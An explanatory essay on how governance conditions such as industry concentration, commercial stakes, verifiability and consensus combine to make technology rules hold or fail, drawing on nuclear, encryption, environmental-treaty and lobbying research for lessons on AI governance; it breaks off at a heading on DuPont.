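# How Conditions Combine to Make or Break Technology Governance, and Which Combinations Matter Most for AI

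## What it means for governance conditions to interact

Technology governance means limiting or steering what people build and how they use it. Governments do this with laws, treaties and export controls; firms and scientists do it with technical standards and voluntary pauses. These efforts have had mixed results. Dozens of states could have acquired nuclear weapons but only ten have, according to *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer 2024), a comparison of past technologies for the American research organisation RAND. Controls on encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it, were less durable. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption products for about two decades, then dropped most of the restrictions within a few years of 1996.

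Governance conditions interact when the effect of one depends on another. A condition is a feature of the technology, the industry or the political setting that affects whether states or firms agree on a rule and whether the rule holds. For example, a handful of producers can police a rule among themselves or organise to defeat it, and which they do depends on other conditions. Explanations of governance outcomes usually list conditions that make a rule more likely to succeed, such as having only a few firms make the product, inspectors who can check it, and buyers who can switch to something else. Such a list treats each condition as either helpful or harmful, whatever the others are.

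### Regimes and what counts as success

A governance regime is the set of rules, institutions and practices by which states or firms limit or steer a technology. The term comes from international relations, where Krasner's *Structural causes and regime consequences* gave the standard definition in the early 1980s as the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures around which the parties' expectations converge. *The Study of International Regimes* (Levy, Young and Zürn, 1995) classifies regimes by whether the rules are explicit and whether the parties expect one another to keep them. Explicit rules that the parties do not expect one another to keep are a "dead letter", as the many truce agreements in Bosnia were, so a signed agreement is weak evidence that a regime exists. Expectations without formal rules make a tacit regime, such as the superpowers' spheres of influence after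 the Second World War. When there are both explicit rules and shared expectations, clear violations are rare, an injured party complains by pointing to the rule, and the violator does not deny that the rule exists.

A rule succeeds when the parties whose cooperation it needs agree to it and obey it, and it reduces the harm that prompted it.

Compliance and effectiveness occur separately more often than one might expect. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, defines compliance as a match between behaviour and a rule, and effectiveness as the degree to which the rule induces the desired change in behaviour. For most of their history, the international whaling treaties set total quotas at roughly the number of whales the industry wanted to catch, and compliance looked nearly perfect, though evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had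 falsified its figures. The whale population still crashed because the quotas were too high, as Chayes and Chayes (1993) point out in *On compliance*. Vermeer defines governance failure as an adverse outcome that results from a breach of existing controls. That definition would miss most of what went wrong with whaling, because apart from the Soviet catches there was no breach.

Young (2011), in *Effectiveness of international environmental regimes*, gives a way to put a number on effect. Take the actual result (AP), the result there would have been with no regime (NR), and the best result the parties could jointly have reached, which the literature calls the collective optimum (CO). Then

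E = (AP − NR) / (CO − NR),

which is the share of the possible improvement that the regime delivered. With invented figures: if a technology would cause 100 accidents a year without a rule, causes 70 with it, and would cause 40 under the best achievable rule, then E = (70 − 100) / (40 − 100) = 0.5. Young concedes that the measure is hard to apply, and the reason is plain enough, since nobody ever observes NR.

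Regimes can change behaviour without solving the problem. Young cites a study of 37 cases by Miles and colleagues in which half the regimes changed behaviour and 35% played a significant part in solving the problem. Regimes can also succeed for a time and then fail, as the one for North Pacific fur seals did. This matters when asking which conditions help rules last, because loose rules are easy to keep. A condition may look helpful only because it tends to occur alongside rules that require little change. Still, compliance is often the only thing anyone has measured, and Chayes and Chayes think it is a fair first approximation to effectiveness, provided one remembers that, as with whaling, it can leave the problem unsolved.

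### Where lists of conditions come from

Vermeer's comparison illustrates how people draw up such lists and how much the lists leave open. Vermeer picked nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption products and genetic engineering mainly because influential people were already proposing to copy parts of their governance for AI, and also because the four differ from one another. Vermeer then drew the characteristics from these cases, choosing ones that appear in at least one of them, and does not call the list exhaustive.

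| Characteristic in Vermeer's comparison | Encryption | Genetic engineering | Internet | Nuclear technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poses a danger to safety or security | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Dual use (civilian and military) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hard for newcomers to enter the field | No | No | Less and less | Yes |
| Physical assets that governments can control | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

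The scores for genetic engineering describe the period around the 1975 Asilomar conference. About 140 scientists, lawyers, journalists and officials met there and agreed on how research on recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together from different organisms) could safely resume after a voluntary pause.

Four yes-or-no characteristics allow sixteen different profiles, and four technologies can fill at most four of them, so the evidence on how the characteristics combine is thin. Encryption and genetic engineering differ in two of the characteristics, dual use and physical assets. The controls on encryption collapsed, while the pause on recombinant DNA held. Either characteristic might explain the different outcomes, or both together, or neither. The outcome can also differ within a single technology. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first babies with edited genomes. The work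 violated Chinese regulations, and other researchers knew about it and did not stop it. Vermeer counts this as a failure of governance, yet genetic engineering still depended on physical laboratories and patients, as it had in 1975, and the barriers to entry were still low.

In Vermeer's account, the level of consensus had changed. The recombinant DNA researchers were a small community arguing about a narrow technical question of safety. Editing human embryos raised ethical questions, gave more people a say, and involved larger commercial interests. Consensus is one of the main themes of Vermeer's study, but the table has no row for it.

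Vermeer's advice on AI is conditional. If AI poses serious risks, takes large resources to build and depends on physical assets that inspectors can monitor, Vermeer would borrow from nuclear governance. If AI poses substantial risks but takes few resources to build, Vermeer advises wariness of aggressive controls, because the encryption precedent suggests that they would set national security against economic security and might still not work. So whether high risk favors strict control depends on the other conditions.

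Six conditions matter most in the cases that bear on AI. Industrial concentration is how much of a market or its production capacity a few firms hold. Commercial stakes are the profit firms expect to gain or lose from a rule. A substitute is another product or method that serves most of the same purposes as the restricted technology with less harm. Verifiability is how reliably others can find out whether a party follows a rule. Rivalry is a relation in which one party's gain in power or market position is another's loss. Consensus on harm is how far the parties needed for a rule to work agree that the technology does a particular kind of damage and that the damage is worth preventing.

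These only partly overlap with Vermeer's rows. High barriers to entry tend to produce concentration, and inspectors can count physical assets. Vermeer has no row for commercial stakes or substitutes, although in Vermeer's account commercial stakes explain much of what happened with encryption.

### The arithmetic

Two conditions interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. Suppose someone tracked several hundred rules on risky products and recorded what share of the rules survived for ten years. They grouped the rules by whether a few firms dominated the industry and by whether the rule put a little or a lot of profit at risk.

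| Invented survival rates | Dispersed industry | Concentrated industry | Effect of concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | 50% | 60% | +10 points |
| High stakes | 45% | 20% | −25 points |

Concentration adds 10 points when stakes are low and subtracts 25 when they are high. The interaction is the difference between those two effects, −25 − 10 = −35 points. Reading down the columns gives the same figure, since high stakes subtract 5 points in dispersed industries and 40 in concentrated ones. Because the arithmetic is symmetrical, we need an account of the mechanism to tell whether stakes change the effect of concentration or concentration changes the effect of stakes.

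Statisticians usually write this as a regression with a product term:

Y = b0 + b1X + b2Z + b3XZ

Here Y is the survival rate, X is 1 for a concentrated industry and 0 for a dispersed one, and Z is 1 for high stakes and 0 for low. The invented figures give b0 = 50, b1 = 10, b2 = −5 and b3 = −35. To get the effect of concentration, set X to 1, set it to 0, and subtract:

(b0 + b1 + b2Z + b3Z) − (b0 + b2Z) = b1 + b3Z

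With low stakes (Z = 0) that comes to 10, and with high stakes (Z = 1) to 10 − 35 = −25.

The coefficient b1 is the effect of X only where Z is zero, but researchers often misread it as the effect of X in general. The political scientist Golder, who publishes guidance on such models, and two co-authors reviewed articles from three leading political science journals for 1998 to 2002. Of the 101 articles they scored on this point, 63 misread b1 this way. They also found that 49 of 156 articles left out one of the separate terms, b1X or b2Z. Dropping b2Z in the example would assume that stakes make no difference in dispersed industries, which needs evidence.

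Ignoring the interaction altogether can lead to a worse error. Suppose five in every seven of the invented industries face low stakes, and the same share of industries is concentrated at both levels of stakes. The average effect of concentration is then (5 × 10 − 2 × 25) / 7 = 0. A careful researcher with excellent data would report that concentration does not matter, which would be wrong for every industry in the sample.

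Whether a weaker interaction appears can depend on the scale used to measure it. Suppose a condition raises survival from 10% to 20% in one setting and from 30% to 60% in another (these figures are also invented). There is an interaction in percentage points, because the second gain is three times the first, but none in ratios, because survival doubles in both settings. A reversal like the one in the table appears on both scales, because a gain in one setting and a loss in the other remain a gain and a loss however they are measured.

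### Four forms

The best empirical figures come from research on environmental treaties. *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (Breitmeier, Underdal and Young, 2011) compares two data sets in which experts scored international regimes on their conditions and results. One has 37 usable cases from 14 regimes, including nuclear non-proliferation, and the other has 172 expert codings from 23 regimes. The samples are small and the scores are judgements, but the patterns are instructive.

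One condition can amplify another. Breitmeier and colleagues call a problem malignant when the parties' interests conflict. In the smaller data set, malignancy alone had a weak link with changes in behaviour, with an average partial correlation of −0.11, against −0.36 for uncertainty about the problem. The two together were far worse than either alone, and Breitmeier and colleagues call the combination "lethal" for problem-solving. Solid knowledge weakened the effect of conflicting interests. The larger data set shows a similar but weaker pattern for problem-solving and none for compliance. In the same study, the odds of significant improvement in behaviour were nineteen to one when a capable regime faced a benign and well-understood problem, and one to eight when a weak regime faced a malignant and poorly understood one. Three conditions differ between those cases, so their separate effects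 could produce a gap that large without any interaction.

A condition can also reverse another's effect. One example is the power of what this literature calls "pushers", the parties that press for a regime. In the larger data set, the correlation between pusher power and the regime's contribution to compliance was 0.53 where interests clashed most and −0.14 where they largely converged. The −0.14 is small and may show only that the benefit disappears. For the regime's contribution to solving the problem, though, the correlations were 0.09 and −0.51, and Breitmeier and colleagues mark the −0.51 as highly significant. Power seems to help force a decision on parties who disagree, but it is less clear why it would do harm where they agree.

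Some conditions matter only when another is present. A move from consensus to majority voting improved regimes mainly, and perhaps only, where power already favoured the pushers, because majority voting doesn't help a side that cannot assemble a majority. Mello (2023), in *Qualitative comparative analysis*, calls this conjunctural causation, in which two or more conditions jointly bring about an outcome that none of them produces without the others. Mello's example is a contentious policy that needs both a leader who wants it and a window of opportunity. Adding up points for each condition misjudges such cases badly, because a case with only one of the two conditions gets half the points even though the outcome does not occur.

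In the last form, one condition may bring about or destroy another over time. This is not strictly an interaction as the formula defines it, because b3 could be zero throughout. Clark and Golder's *Interaction Models* distinguishes interaction, or moderation (one variable changes another's effect), from mediation (one variable works through another). Anyone judging whether a rule will last needs to consider both, since the conditions at signing may not hold ten years later.

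Encryption is the clearest case in Vermeer's set. In the 1970s the National Security Agency tried to stop the spread of new cryptographic research, and its heavy-handed approach led to congressional hearings. In 1979 it began talks with academics instead, and they reached a consensus on the legitimate need for security review of research and on its limits. Over the next two decades banks, online shops and hospitals came to need strong encryption, and the export rules cost American software firms sales to foreign competitors. The consensus "largely evaporated", in Vermeer's words, and the controls then fell away too. Vermeer also blames officials who stopped consulting the private sector, so a better-run regime might have preserved the agreement for longer.

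### Three combinations to test

Three pairs of conditions seem especially likely to determine whether a technology rule holds, and one can make a falsifiable claim about each.

The claim about concentration and commercial stakes describes a reversal like the one in the invented table. A concentrated industry makes a rule easier to agree on and maintain when the leading firms would lose little or even gain from it, and easier to block when they would lose a lot. The usual example is DuPont, the chemical company that opposed limits on ozone-destroying refrigerants and later backed them.

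The claim that verifiability and rivalry interact means that verifiability matters mostly when the parties are rivals. Parties with no reason to cheat can accept a rule that nobody checks, and Young notes that the absence of a world government is not much of an obstacle in such cases. But rivals, such as states negotiating an arms treaty, may never agree to a rule that neither side can check.

The third claim is that consensus on harm produces a lasting rule only when a tolerable substitute exists, which is a common reading of the 1987 ozone treaty. This claim is the hardest of the three to test because the two conditions may not be separate. People find it easier to admit that a product does harm once they can do without it, and when that happens, the substitute helps create the consensus as well as make it effective.

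## How to check a suspected interaction against past regimes

The right way to check whether one condition changes another's effect depends mostly on how many past cases there are. With four or five well-chosen cases, a researcher can compare matched pairs. With a dozen or more, they can use qualitative comparative analysis (QCA), which sorts cases by their combination of conditions. A regression with a product term probably requires at least a couple of hundred cases.

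### Matched pairs

A matched pair is two cases that agree on every relevant condition except one. If their outcomes differ, that condition is the likely reason. One pair shows the condition's effect in a single setting, so testing for an interaction takes a second pair that differs in the same condition but comes from a different setting. The researcher lists the conditions that might matter, scores each case on them, looks for pairs, and compares the effects. The researcher has to use theory to choose which conditions to list, because any two treaties differ in hundreds of ways.

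The political scientist Olav Schram Stokke studied ten attempts to shame states into changing how they fished for cod in the Barents Sea and the Northwest Atlantic and for krill in the Southern Ocean. Five worked. He scored each attempt on five conditions: whether the fishing regime's scientific advisers backed the critics, whether the target had violated an agreed conservation measure, whether the target needed future deals under the regime, whether the change would be inconvenient, and whether ignoring the criticism would hurt the target politically at home. *Qualitative Comparative Analysis, Necessary Conditions, and Limited Diversity* (Cooper and Glaesser 2016) prints the scores for all ten cases.

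Two of the targets had violated a measure, needed future deals, and faced scientific criticism and an inconvenient change. Only the one that also faced costs at home gave way. Two other targets faced scientific criticism and an inconvenient change, but had violated no measure and needed no future deals. Neither gave way, although one faced costs at home. So among these four, costs at home made a difference only where the target had violated a measure and needed future deals.

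The settings differ in whether the target had violated a measure and whether it needed future deals, and either difference could explain why costs at home matter. In another case, the target had violated no measure, but it needed future deals, faced costs at home, and gave way. The need for deals is therefore the more likely explanation.

This is a decent argument from five cases, but each comparison has only one case on each side, so a single wrong score could invalidate it. Pairs matched this closely are also rare. Ragin and Sonnett (2004) point out in *Between Complexity and Parsimony* that an explanation with four conditions needs four matched cases, each lacking a different condition, and that researchers who cannot find them have to imagine them. Comparing one regime before and after a change gives a closer match, although other things change over time too.

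### Truth tables

QCA makes these comparisons for all the cases at once. The researcher chooses the conditions, scores the cases on them, and lists every possible combination in a truth table with the outcome beside each. With k yes-or-no conditions, the table has 2^k rows. The same five cases all had scientific criticism and an inconvenient change, and here they are sorted by two other conditions.

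| Needs future deals (D) | Political costs at home (H) | Cases | Did the target give way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 2 | Yes |
| Yes | No | 1 | No |
| No | Yes | 1 | No |
| No | No | 1 | No |

Only the top row has successes, so the formula for success is short:

D and H → gives way

The other three rows give a longer formula for failure:

(D and not H) or (not D and H) or (not D and not H) → holds out

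If two rows have the same outcome and differ in one condition, that condition makes no difference there and drops out. The last two rows differ only in H, so they merge into "not D". The second and fourth differ only in D, so they merge into "not H". That leaves:

not D or not H → holds out

Success required both conditions. In the product-term formula, b3 would be 1, and b1 and b2 would both be 0.

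Suppose the case in the second row had never happened. Every target that needed future deals would have given way and every other target would have held out, so "D → gives way" and "D and H → gives way" would both fit perfectly. Choosing between them would require a guess about the empty row. Ragin and Sonnett call such a guess easy if it adds a helpful condition to a combination that already works, and difficult if it removes one. Claiming that D is enough without H removes a helpful condition, so their rule favours the cautious answer, "D and H". The case in the second row shows that this answer is right, at least here.

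Stokke's full table has 32 rows, and the ten cases fill eight of them. Ragin and Sonnett conclude that shaming works when scientific advisers back the critics and either the change is convenient or the target both needs deals (D) and faces costs at home (H). If a computer fills the 24 empty rows in whatever way gives the shortest formula, scientific backing drops out of it, even though all five successes had that backing. Cooper and Glaesser mention another formula that fits all ten cases, in which D and H never work together because H matters only for targets that violated a measure and D only for those that did not.

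The formulas give different predictions for a kind of target that Stokke never observed, a state that had violated no measure, needed future deals, and faced an inconvenient change but no costs at home. Shaming failed against an otherwise identical target that had violated a measure, and a cleaner record is unlikely to make a state easier to shame. So "D and H" is more likely to be right.

Methodologists disagree about how to treat empty rows. Schneider and Wagemann, who wrote a widely used textbook on QCA, would forbid any assumption that contradicts a condition found in every success. Cooper and Glaesser object that the same logic applies to conditions found in every failure. Here that would imply that no state could face criticism without scientific backing over a change it would find convenient, though this is quite possible.

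Many conditions come in degrees, and the fuzzy-set version of QCA scores them from 0 to 1. A case's score on a combination is its lowest score on any condition in it. Researchers measure how consistently a combination goes with an outcome by taking the smaller of each case's combination and outcome scores, adding these up, and dividing by the sum of the combination scores. For three invented cases with combination scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and outcome scores of 1.0, 0.4 and 0.5, consistency is (0.9 + 0.4 + 0.3) / 1.8 = 0.89. By convention, researchers want at least 0.75 before they treat a combination as sufficient for the outcome.

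Mello used this method to study 51 leaders of democracies with troops in the Iraq War, 18 of whom announced an early withdrawal. The researcher has to decide where a category such as "leftist" begins. On a scale from 0 (far left) to 10 (far right), Mello counted governments at 3.75 or below as fully leftist and those at 6.25 or above as not leftist at all. Two rows of Mello's table differ only in partisanship. Both describe a new leader with no election close at hand, a small deployment for the country's means, and no deaths. Consistency with early withdrawal was 0.89 for the leftist leaders, Rudd in Australia and Prodi in Italy, and 0.22 for the leaders of Estonia, Poland and the Czech Republic, who were not leftist. This is again a matched comparison, but with two or three leaders on each side.

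In *Disaggregating International Regimes*, Stokke (2012) applied the fuzzy-set method to a single regime, the Barents Sea fisheries regime, which has a reputation as one of the most successful in the world. One regime normally provides one case, but Stokke got more from it by splitting the problem into three tasks: understanding the fish stocks, setting rules, and changing what the fishing fleets do. For each task, Stokke asked what would have happened without the regime, then divided the evidence into as many observations as possible.

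This keeps much constant, including the sea and the main parties, Norway and Russia. But if a condition never varies in the Barents Sea, neither its effect nor its interactions with other conditions can be observed there. Spilker, in *Does Disaggregation Facilitate Our Understanding of International Regimes?*, adds that coordinating two states is easier than coordinating the 192 parties to the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, so the findings may not apply widely.

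### Regression with a product term

Unlike the other two methods, regression gives the size of an interaction and a margin of error. The researcher scores every case and fits the product-term formula. The main choices are which other conditions to hold constant and what scale to use for the outcome.

The drawback is the number of cases it takes. Suppose n regimes divide evenly among the four combinations of two yes-or-no conditions, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome within each group. The average effect of one condition is a difference between two halves of the sample, so its standard error is

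√(σ²/(n/2) + σ²/(n/2)) = 2σ/√n

The interaction is a difference between differences, calculated from four quarters of the sample, so its standard error is

√(4 × σ²/(n/4)) = 4σ/√n

That is twice as large, and halving a standard error takes four times as many cases.

If the outcome is whether a rule survived, σ is at most 50 percentage points. With the 37 usable cases in the smaller data set that Breitmeier and colleagues analysed, the standard error of an interaction could be 33 points, about as large as the 35-point interaction in the invented example of concentration and stakes. Counting the larger data set's 172 expert codings as separate cases would lower that to 15 points. But they cover only 92 regime components, 80 of which two experts scored separately, and a second coding of the same component does not add a case. With 92 cases the standard error could be 21 points, and an interaction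 strong enough to turn a helpful condition into a harmful one could easily fail a significance test. Real cases are also divided unevenly among the combinations, which increases the standard error further.

### What two databases of environmental regimes show

Breitmeier and colleagues ran the same tests on each of their two data sets instead of merging them, because the two measure success differently. In the smaller one, experts scored changes in behaviour and progress towards the best achievable result, both compared with what would have happened without the regime. In the larger one, experts scored compliance, improvement in the problem, and how much of each the regime had caused.

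Breitmeier and colleagues tested for interaction only indirectly in their regressions. In the larger data set, neither uncertainty nor malignancy (conflict between the parties' interests) had a clear effect on problem-solving when entered separately. Their sum had a significant negative effect in all four models that included it. Breitmeier and colleagues take this as a sign of synergy, but two weak effects in the same direction are easier to detect when added together, whether or not they interact. Splitting the cases by malignancy, as they did when examining the power of pushers (the parties pressing for a regime), gives better evidence.

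For the QCA they reduced every score to high or low. The main combinations that went with success were these.

| Data set | Parties' interests | Result | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Clash | Behaviour changed and the problem eased | Good knowledge of the problem, majority voting, power favouring pushers |
| Larger | Do not clash | High compliance | Good knowledge, majority voting, power *not* favouring pushers |
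| Larger | Do not clash | The problem eased | Good knowledge, no majority voting, power *not* favouring pushers |

Good knowledge appears in every successful combination in the larger data set and in all but one in the smaller one. Because it helped whether or not interests clashed, it comes closest, of the conditions studied, to being useful everywhere, though Breitmeier and colleagues stress that it is not enough by itself.

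Power, by contrast, helped pushers where interests clashed, while its absence went with success where they did not. This fits the reversal in the correlations, but the agreement is less reassuring than it looks because the QCA used the same cases as the correlations and some of its combinations rest on as few as two observations. Breitmeier and colleagues also report in a footnote that the pattern flips if they measure malignancy by the parties' incentives to defect rather than by how incompatible their interests are. The evidence that the effect of power reverses therefore depends on what counts as a malignant problem, and it would be unwise to rely on it heavily.

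Breitmeier and colleagues used their main conditions, plus one feature of each regime, to predict changes in effectiveness from one period to the next. The model correctly predicted 55% to 82% of the improvements, depending on the measure. Most discouragingly, it missed every decline, and none of the declines it predicted happened. These data are therefore a better guide to what makes regimes improve than to what makes them decline.

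### Errors peculiar to interactions

Some combinations of conditions never occur. A truth table shows these as empty rows, but a regression can hide them because its formula produces a prediction for any combination, including one that no regime has ever had. Counting the cases in each combination before running any analysis reveals the gaps. Collecting more cases helps less than one would hope. Ragin and Sonnett cite a survey of 758 people in which five conditions gave 32 possible combinations, of which eight were empty and 13 held almost 97% of the people.

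If experts score conditions after they know a regime's outcome, their scores can show an interaction that doesn't exist. When two conditions are both hard to judge, an expert who knows that the regime succeeded will tend to score both as present, and one who knows that it failed will tend to score one as missing. For instance, an expert can easily infer whether a change was "inconvenient" for a state from whether the state made it. If this happens for every regime, all the successes land in the "both present" row and all the failures land elsewhere, which looks like a perfect interaction.

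A suspiciously clean table is one symptom, and disagreement between experts is another. In the two environmental databases, power is scored as being on the pushers' side in 42% and 70% of cases. Different samples explain part of that gap. But when the same regime had different scores for power, the score in the larger database was more favourable to the pushers about 70% of the time. The best protection is to have people who do not know the outcome score each condition from documents written before the outcome. For weapons technologies, they would work from engineering descriptions, not treaty histories.

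Sometimes one condition causes the other. Spilker raises a version of this problem against Stokke's book. States need some shared understanding of a problem before they will create a regime, so a researcher who credits the regime with that understanding will overestimate the regime's effect. In a table, the sign is that the two conditions nearly always appear together, leaving few cases with only one of them to help separate their effects. Dates can help. Patents, for example, can show whether work on replacements for ozone-destroying chemicals picked up before or after the 1987 treaty. Ragin suggested in 1987, and *QCA extensions* repeats, that a truth table can also include the order of events as a separate condition ("the substitute came before the consensus", yes or no). Breitmeier and colleagues concede that their data are too crude to follow such processes over time.

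Finally, an interaction can appear in percentage points but not in ratios. In the earlier example, survival rose from 10% to 20% in one setting and from 30% to 60% in the other, so it doubled in both. Logistic regression, the usual method for yes-or-no outcomes, adds a further complication because it uses odds, the chance of survival divided by the chance of failure. The odds rise from 0.11 to 0.25 in the first setting, a factor of 2.25, and from 0.43 to 1.5 in the second, a factor of 3.5, so the interaction appears again. All of these calculations are correct, but reporting only one may mislead readers, so it is safer to publish the four survival rates. Percentage points are usually the right scale for deciding where to spend effort on a rule, because they give the number of extra rules that survive, 10 in every hundred in the first setting and 30 in the second.

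## How to judge whether a concentrated industry will fight a rule or back it

A few large firms can organise more easily than many small ones, so a concentrated industry can push harder for what its members want. Whether they want a rule depends on what it would do to their profits. These two points would explain the suspected reversal, in which concentration helps a rule when stakes are low and hurts it when they are high.

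### Why a few firms organise more easily

The economist Mancur Olson argued in the 1960s that small groups find it easier to act together than large ones. When an industry defeats a rule, every firm benefits, even those that didn't help, so each is tempted to let the others pay for the campaign. Suppose, as an illustration, that a rule would cost an industry $100 million and a campaign to defeat it would cost $10 million. If two equal firms share the market, each stands to lose $50 million, and either would come out ahead by paying for the whole campaign alone. If a thousand equal firms share it, each stands to lose $100,000, and none would come out ahead by doing so. The people the rule protects usually have even less reason to act. If the rule is worth $200 million to 20 million people, each has $10 at stake, and few will write to a legislator over that amount.

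Olson thought this explained why single industries so often win tariffs and tax loopholes at everyone else's expense. He did not think business as a whole had the same advantage. It is a large group whose members are tempted to leave the lobbying to others, and on broad national questions it faces opposition from organised labour and other large groups. So a concentrated industry should have most power over a narrow rule that few outsiders are watching.

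A concentrated industry can also back a rule. Oye and Maxwell (1994), in *Self-Interest and Environmental Management*, compared environmental rules by who gained and who paid. Where the regulated firms gain and the costs are spread thinly over many people, the firms lobby to keep the rule and it tends to be stable. Oye and Maxwell call these cases Stiglerian, after the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries often seek regulation for their own benefit. In the cases they call Olsonian, many people benefit and a few bear the costs, and those few organise against the rule and make it unstable. Compensating them can give them roughly the same incentives as firms in a Stiglerian case.

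### How competition changes what a rule is worth

Olson's argument is about the difficulty of acting together. *Political Power and Market Power* (Cowgill, Prat and Valletti, 2024) adds a reason that applies even when firms cooperate perfectly on lobbying. Competing firms pass part of the gain from any political favour on to their customers, so the favour is worth less to them than to a single merged firm.

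Their model starts with demand for a product:

P = A + R − Q

P is the price, Q is the total quantity sold, and A is the size of the market. R is the amount by which regulation raises demand for the existing firms' product. A tariff on imports or a barrier against newcomers makes R positive. Each unit costs 1 to make. M is A − 1, the gap between the most any buyer would pay without regulation and the cost of production.

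Take two competing firms that make q1 and q2 units. The profit of the first is

(M + R − q1 − q2) × q1

and it is highest when q1 = (M + R − q2)/2. The second firm reasons in the same way, so each makes (M + R)/3 units. The price then exceeds the cost by (M + R)/3 as well, each firm earns (M + R)²/9, and the two together earn 2(M + R)²/9.

If they merge, the new firm chooses the total quantity alone. Its profit, (M + R − Q) × Q, is highest at Q = (M + R)/2, where it earns (M + R)²/4.

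The value of regulation is the rate at which these profits rise with R. At R = 0, that rate is 4M/9 for the two competitors combined and M/2 for the merged firm.

| Market size (M) | Value of a unit of R to two competitors jointly | Value of a unit of R to a merged firm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 90 | 40 | 45 | 5 |

The gap grows tenfold with the size of the market, while the merged firm's advantage stays at 12.5%. Concentration and stakes therefore interact when the advantage is measured in money, but not when it is measured as a ratio. Money is the better measure here because campaigns cost money. Suppose winning one unit of R costs 42. In the larger market, the merged firm would pay for the campaign, but the two competitors would not, even if they cooperated perfectly. In the smaller market, neither the merged firm nor the competitors would pay.

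That example favors the theory somewhat, because the difference appears only in markets with M between 84 and about 95. In this model, going from many firms to a few matters much more than going from two firms to one. By the same algebra, when M is 90, a unit of R is jointly worth about 15 to ten competing firms and less than 2 to a hundred firms.

In the second half of the model, which covers lobbying, the regulator would prefer R = 0. Moving away from it lowers the regulator's payoff by wR²/2, where w measures how much the regulator minds. The firms compensate the regulator with campaign contributions, useful information and other help. The regulator then chooses the R that maximises industry profit minus wR²/2, which is 4M/(9w − 4) with two firms and M/(2w − 1) after a merger. With M = 9 and w = 1, the merger raises R from 7.2 to 9 and total lobbying from 25.9 to 40.5.

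All of this concerns firms winning favours, so applying it to firms that resist safety rules is an inference. A rule that shrinks demand for the product works like a fall in R, and by the same arithmetic the merged firm would lose more from it than two competitors would. The algebra allows for this because, as Cowgill and colleagues note, the regulator's preferred policy need not be zero, so it could be a restriction that firms pay to loosen. But their examples are tariffs and barriers to entry. A safety rule can also be a barrier to entry if it costs so much to follow that newcomers stay out. It then raises R, and the existing firms should want it.

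Firms also lobby against one another. A 2021 version of *Political Power and Market Power* (Cowgill, Prat and Valletti, 2021) includes a second kind of regulation that helps one firm and hurts its competitor, such as a favourable ruling in a dispute between them. With a market size of 9 and no production costs, the first unit of such help raises the winner's profit by 4 and lowers the loser's by 2. In the model, both firms spend heavily on lobbying, partly to protect themselves from each other. A merger ends this contest and cuts their total lobbying by about half. So a merger should increase lobbying on rules that affect the firms alike and reduce it on rules that help one at the other's expense.

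### What lobbying records show

To test the model, Cowgill and colleagues combined records of US mergers, federal lobbying and campaign contributions from 1999 to 2017. They grouped firms that would eventually merge and added up each group's lobbying, including before the merger, so that spending would not seem to rise merely because one company had absorbed another's lobbyists. The sample has about 12,000 groups, most of which are a single firm that never merged in the data.

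One of two estimates of how mergers affect lobbying compares each group's spending before and after its mergers, using other groups as a baseline and holding revenue, industry trends and election cycles constant. By this estimate, a merger adds about $70,000 of lobbying per half-year. The merger may not be the cause, though, because something else, such as a new foreign competitor, might prompt firms both to merge and to lobby.

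The other method relies on the fact that mergers come in waves. It predicts how many mergers a group would make from merger activity in the industries where it earns its revenue, and counts only those predicted mergers. The estimated increase in spending is $140,000 to $180,000 per half-year. One firm's circumstances are less likely to distort this estimate, but events that affect a whole industry still can, since changes in regulation can set off merger waves. Across both methods, the increase is 15% to 35% of merging firms' average spending.

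The increase in lobbying spending after a merger was larger for bigger firms, at about $66,000 per half-year for groups with above-median revenue and $16,000 for the rest, and the smaller figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is only weak support for the idea that stakes matter, because a big firm would add more dollars even if every firm raised its spending by the same percentage. Stronger evidence is that the effect shrank by about $8,000 for each additional industry represented among the merging firms. In the model, a merger raises the value of lobbying by ending competition between the firms, so the effect should be smaller when they are in different industries and compete less.

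Cowgill and colleagues also checked whether merged firms lobby more because they attract more hostile attention. They used a measure of how much a company's calls with investors focus on political risk, and found no rise after mergers.

McCarty and Shahshahani (2023), in *Testing Political Antitrust*, looked for the same link across whole sectors of the American economy and did not find it. They measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage shares. Sectors with more concentrated sales did not have more concentrated lobbying, and in some versions of the analysis they had less. Concentrated sectors also did not spend a larger share of their revenue on lobbying, and this comparison is the most direct test of Olson's argument in either study. Within a sector, a firm with ten times another's revenue spent only about three times as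 much on lobbying, and this pattern also held for the four largest firms.

Both sets of results can be true. The sector study divides the whole economy into only 20 sectors, so its concentration figures are a poor guide to whether two particular firms compete for the same customers. McCarty and Shahshahani also lacked concentration figures for eight of the 20, including manufacturing, which contains the chemical industry. An extra $180,000 per half-year after a merger would be hard to see in data that coarse. The merger study is therefore better evidence that concentration changes what firms do, and the sector study is a good reason to doubt that the effect is large.

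The number of lobbying disclosures that mention a rule's subject is a better sign of a fight over that rule than a company's total lobbying budget, which can barely change even when the fight is serious. McCarty and Shahshahani found that when Congress debated the Affordable Care Act, a major health insurance law, in 2009 and 2010, total lobbying by insurers, drug companies and medical associations stayed about the same. But lobbying on health issues jumped, because these groups redirected lobbyists they already paid for.

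Critics of the sector study say that lobbying disclosures miss too much. An article in The Sling gives the example of money spent on academic research and lawsuits, which the disclosures rarely include. McCarty and Shahshahani accept that other channels exist but cite research suggesting that companies use them alongside lobbying, not instead of it. The American Economic Liberties Project's *Democracy for Sale*, a report from a group that campaigns against monopolies, found that higher concentration went with more lobbying among internet companies, drug manufacturers, and oil and gas producers. The group selected those three industries, so there may still be no pattern across the economy.

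These studies are evidence about how hard a concentrated industry pushes, but none separates lobbying for a rule from lobbying against one, and none tracks whether a rule survived. The best evidence about which side an industry will take is a case in which one dominant firm pushed both ways.

### Why DuPont changed sides

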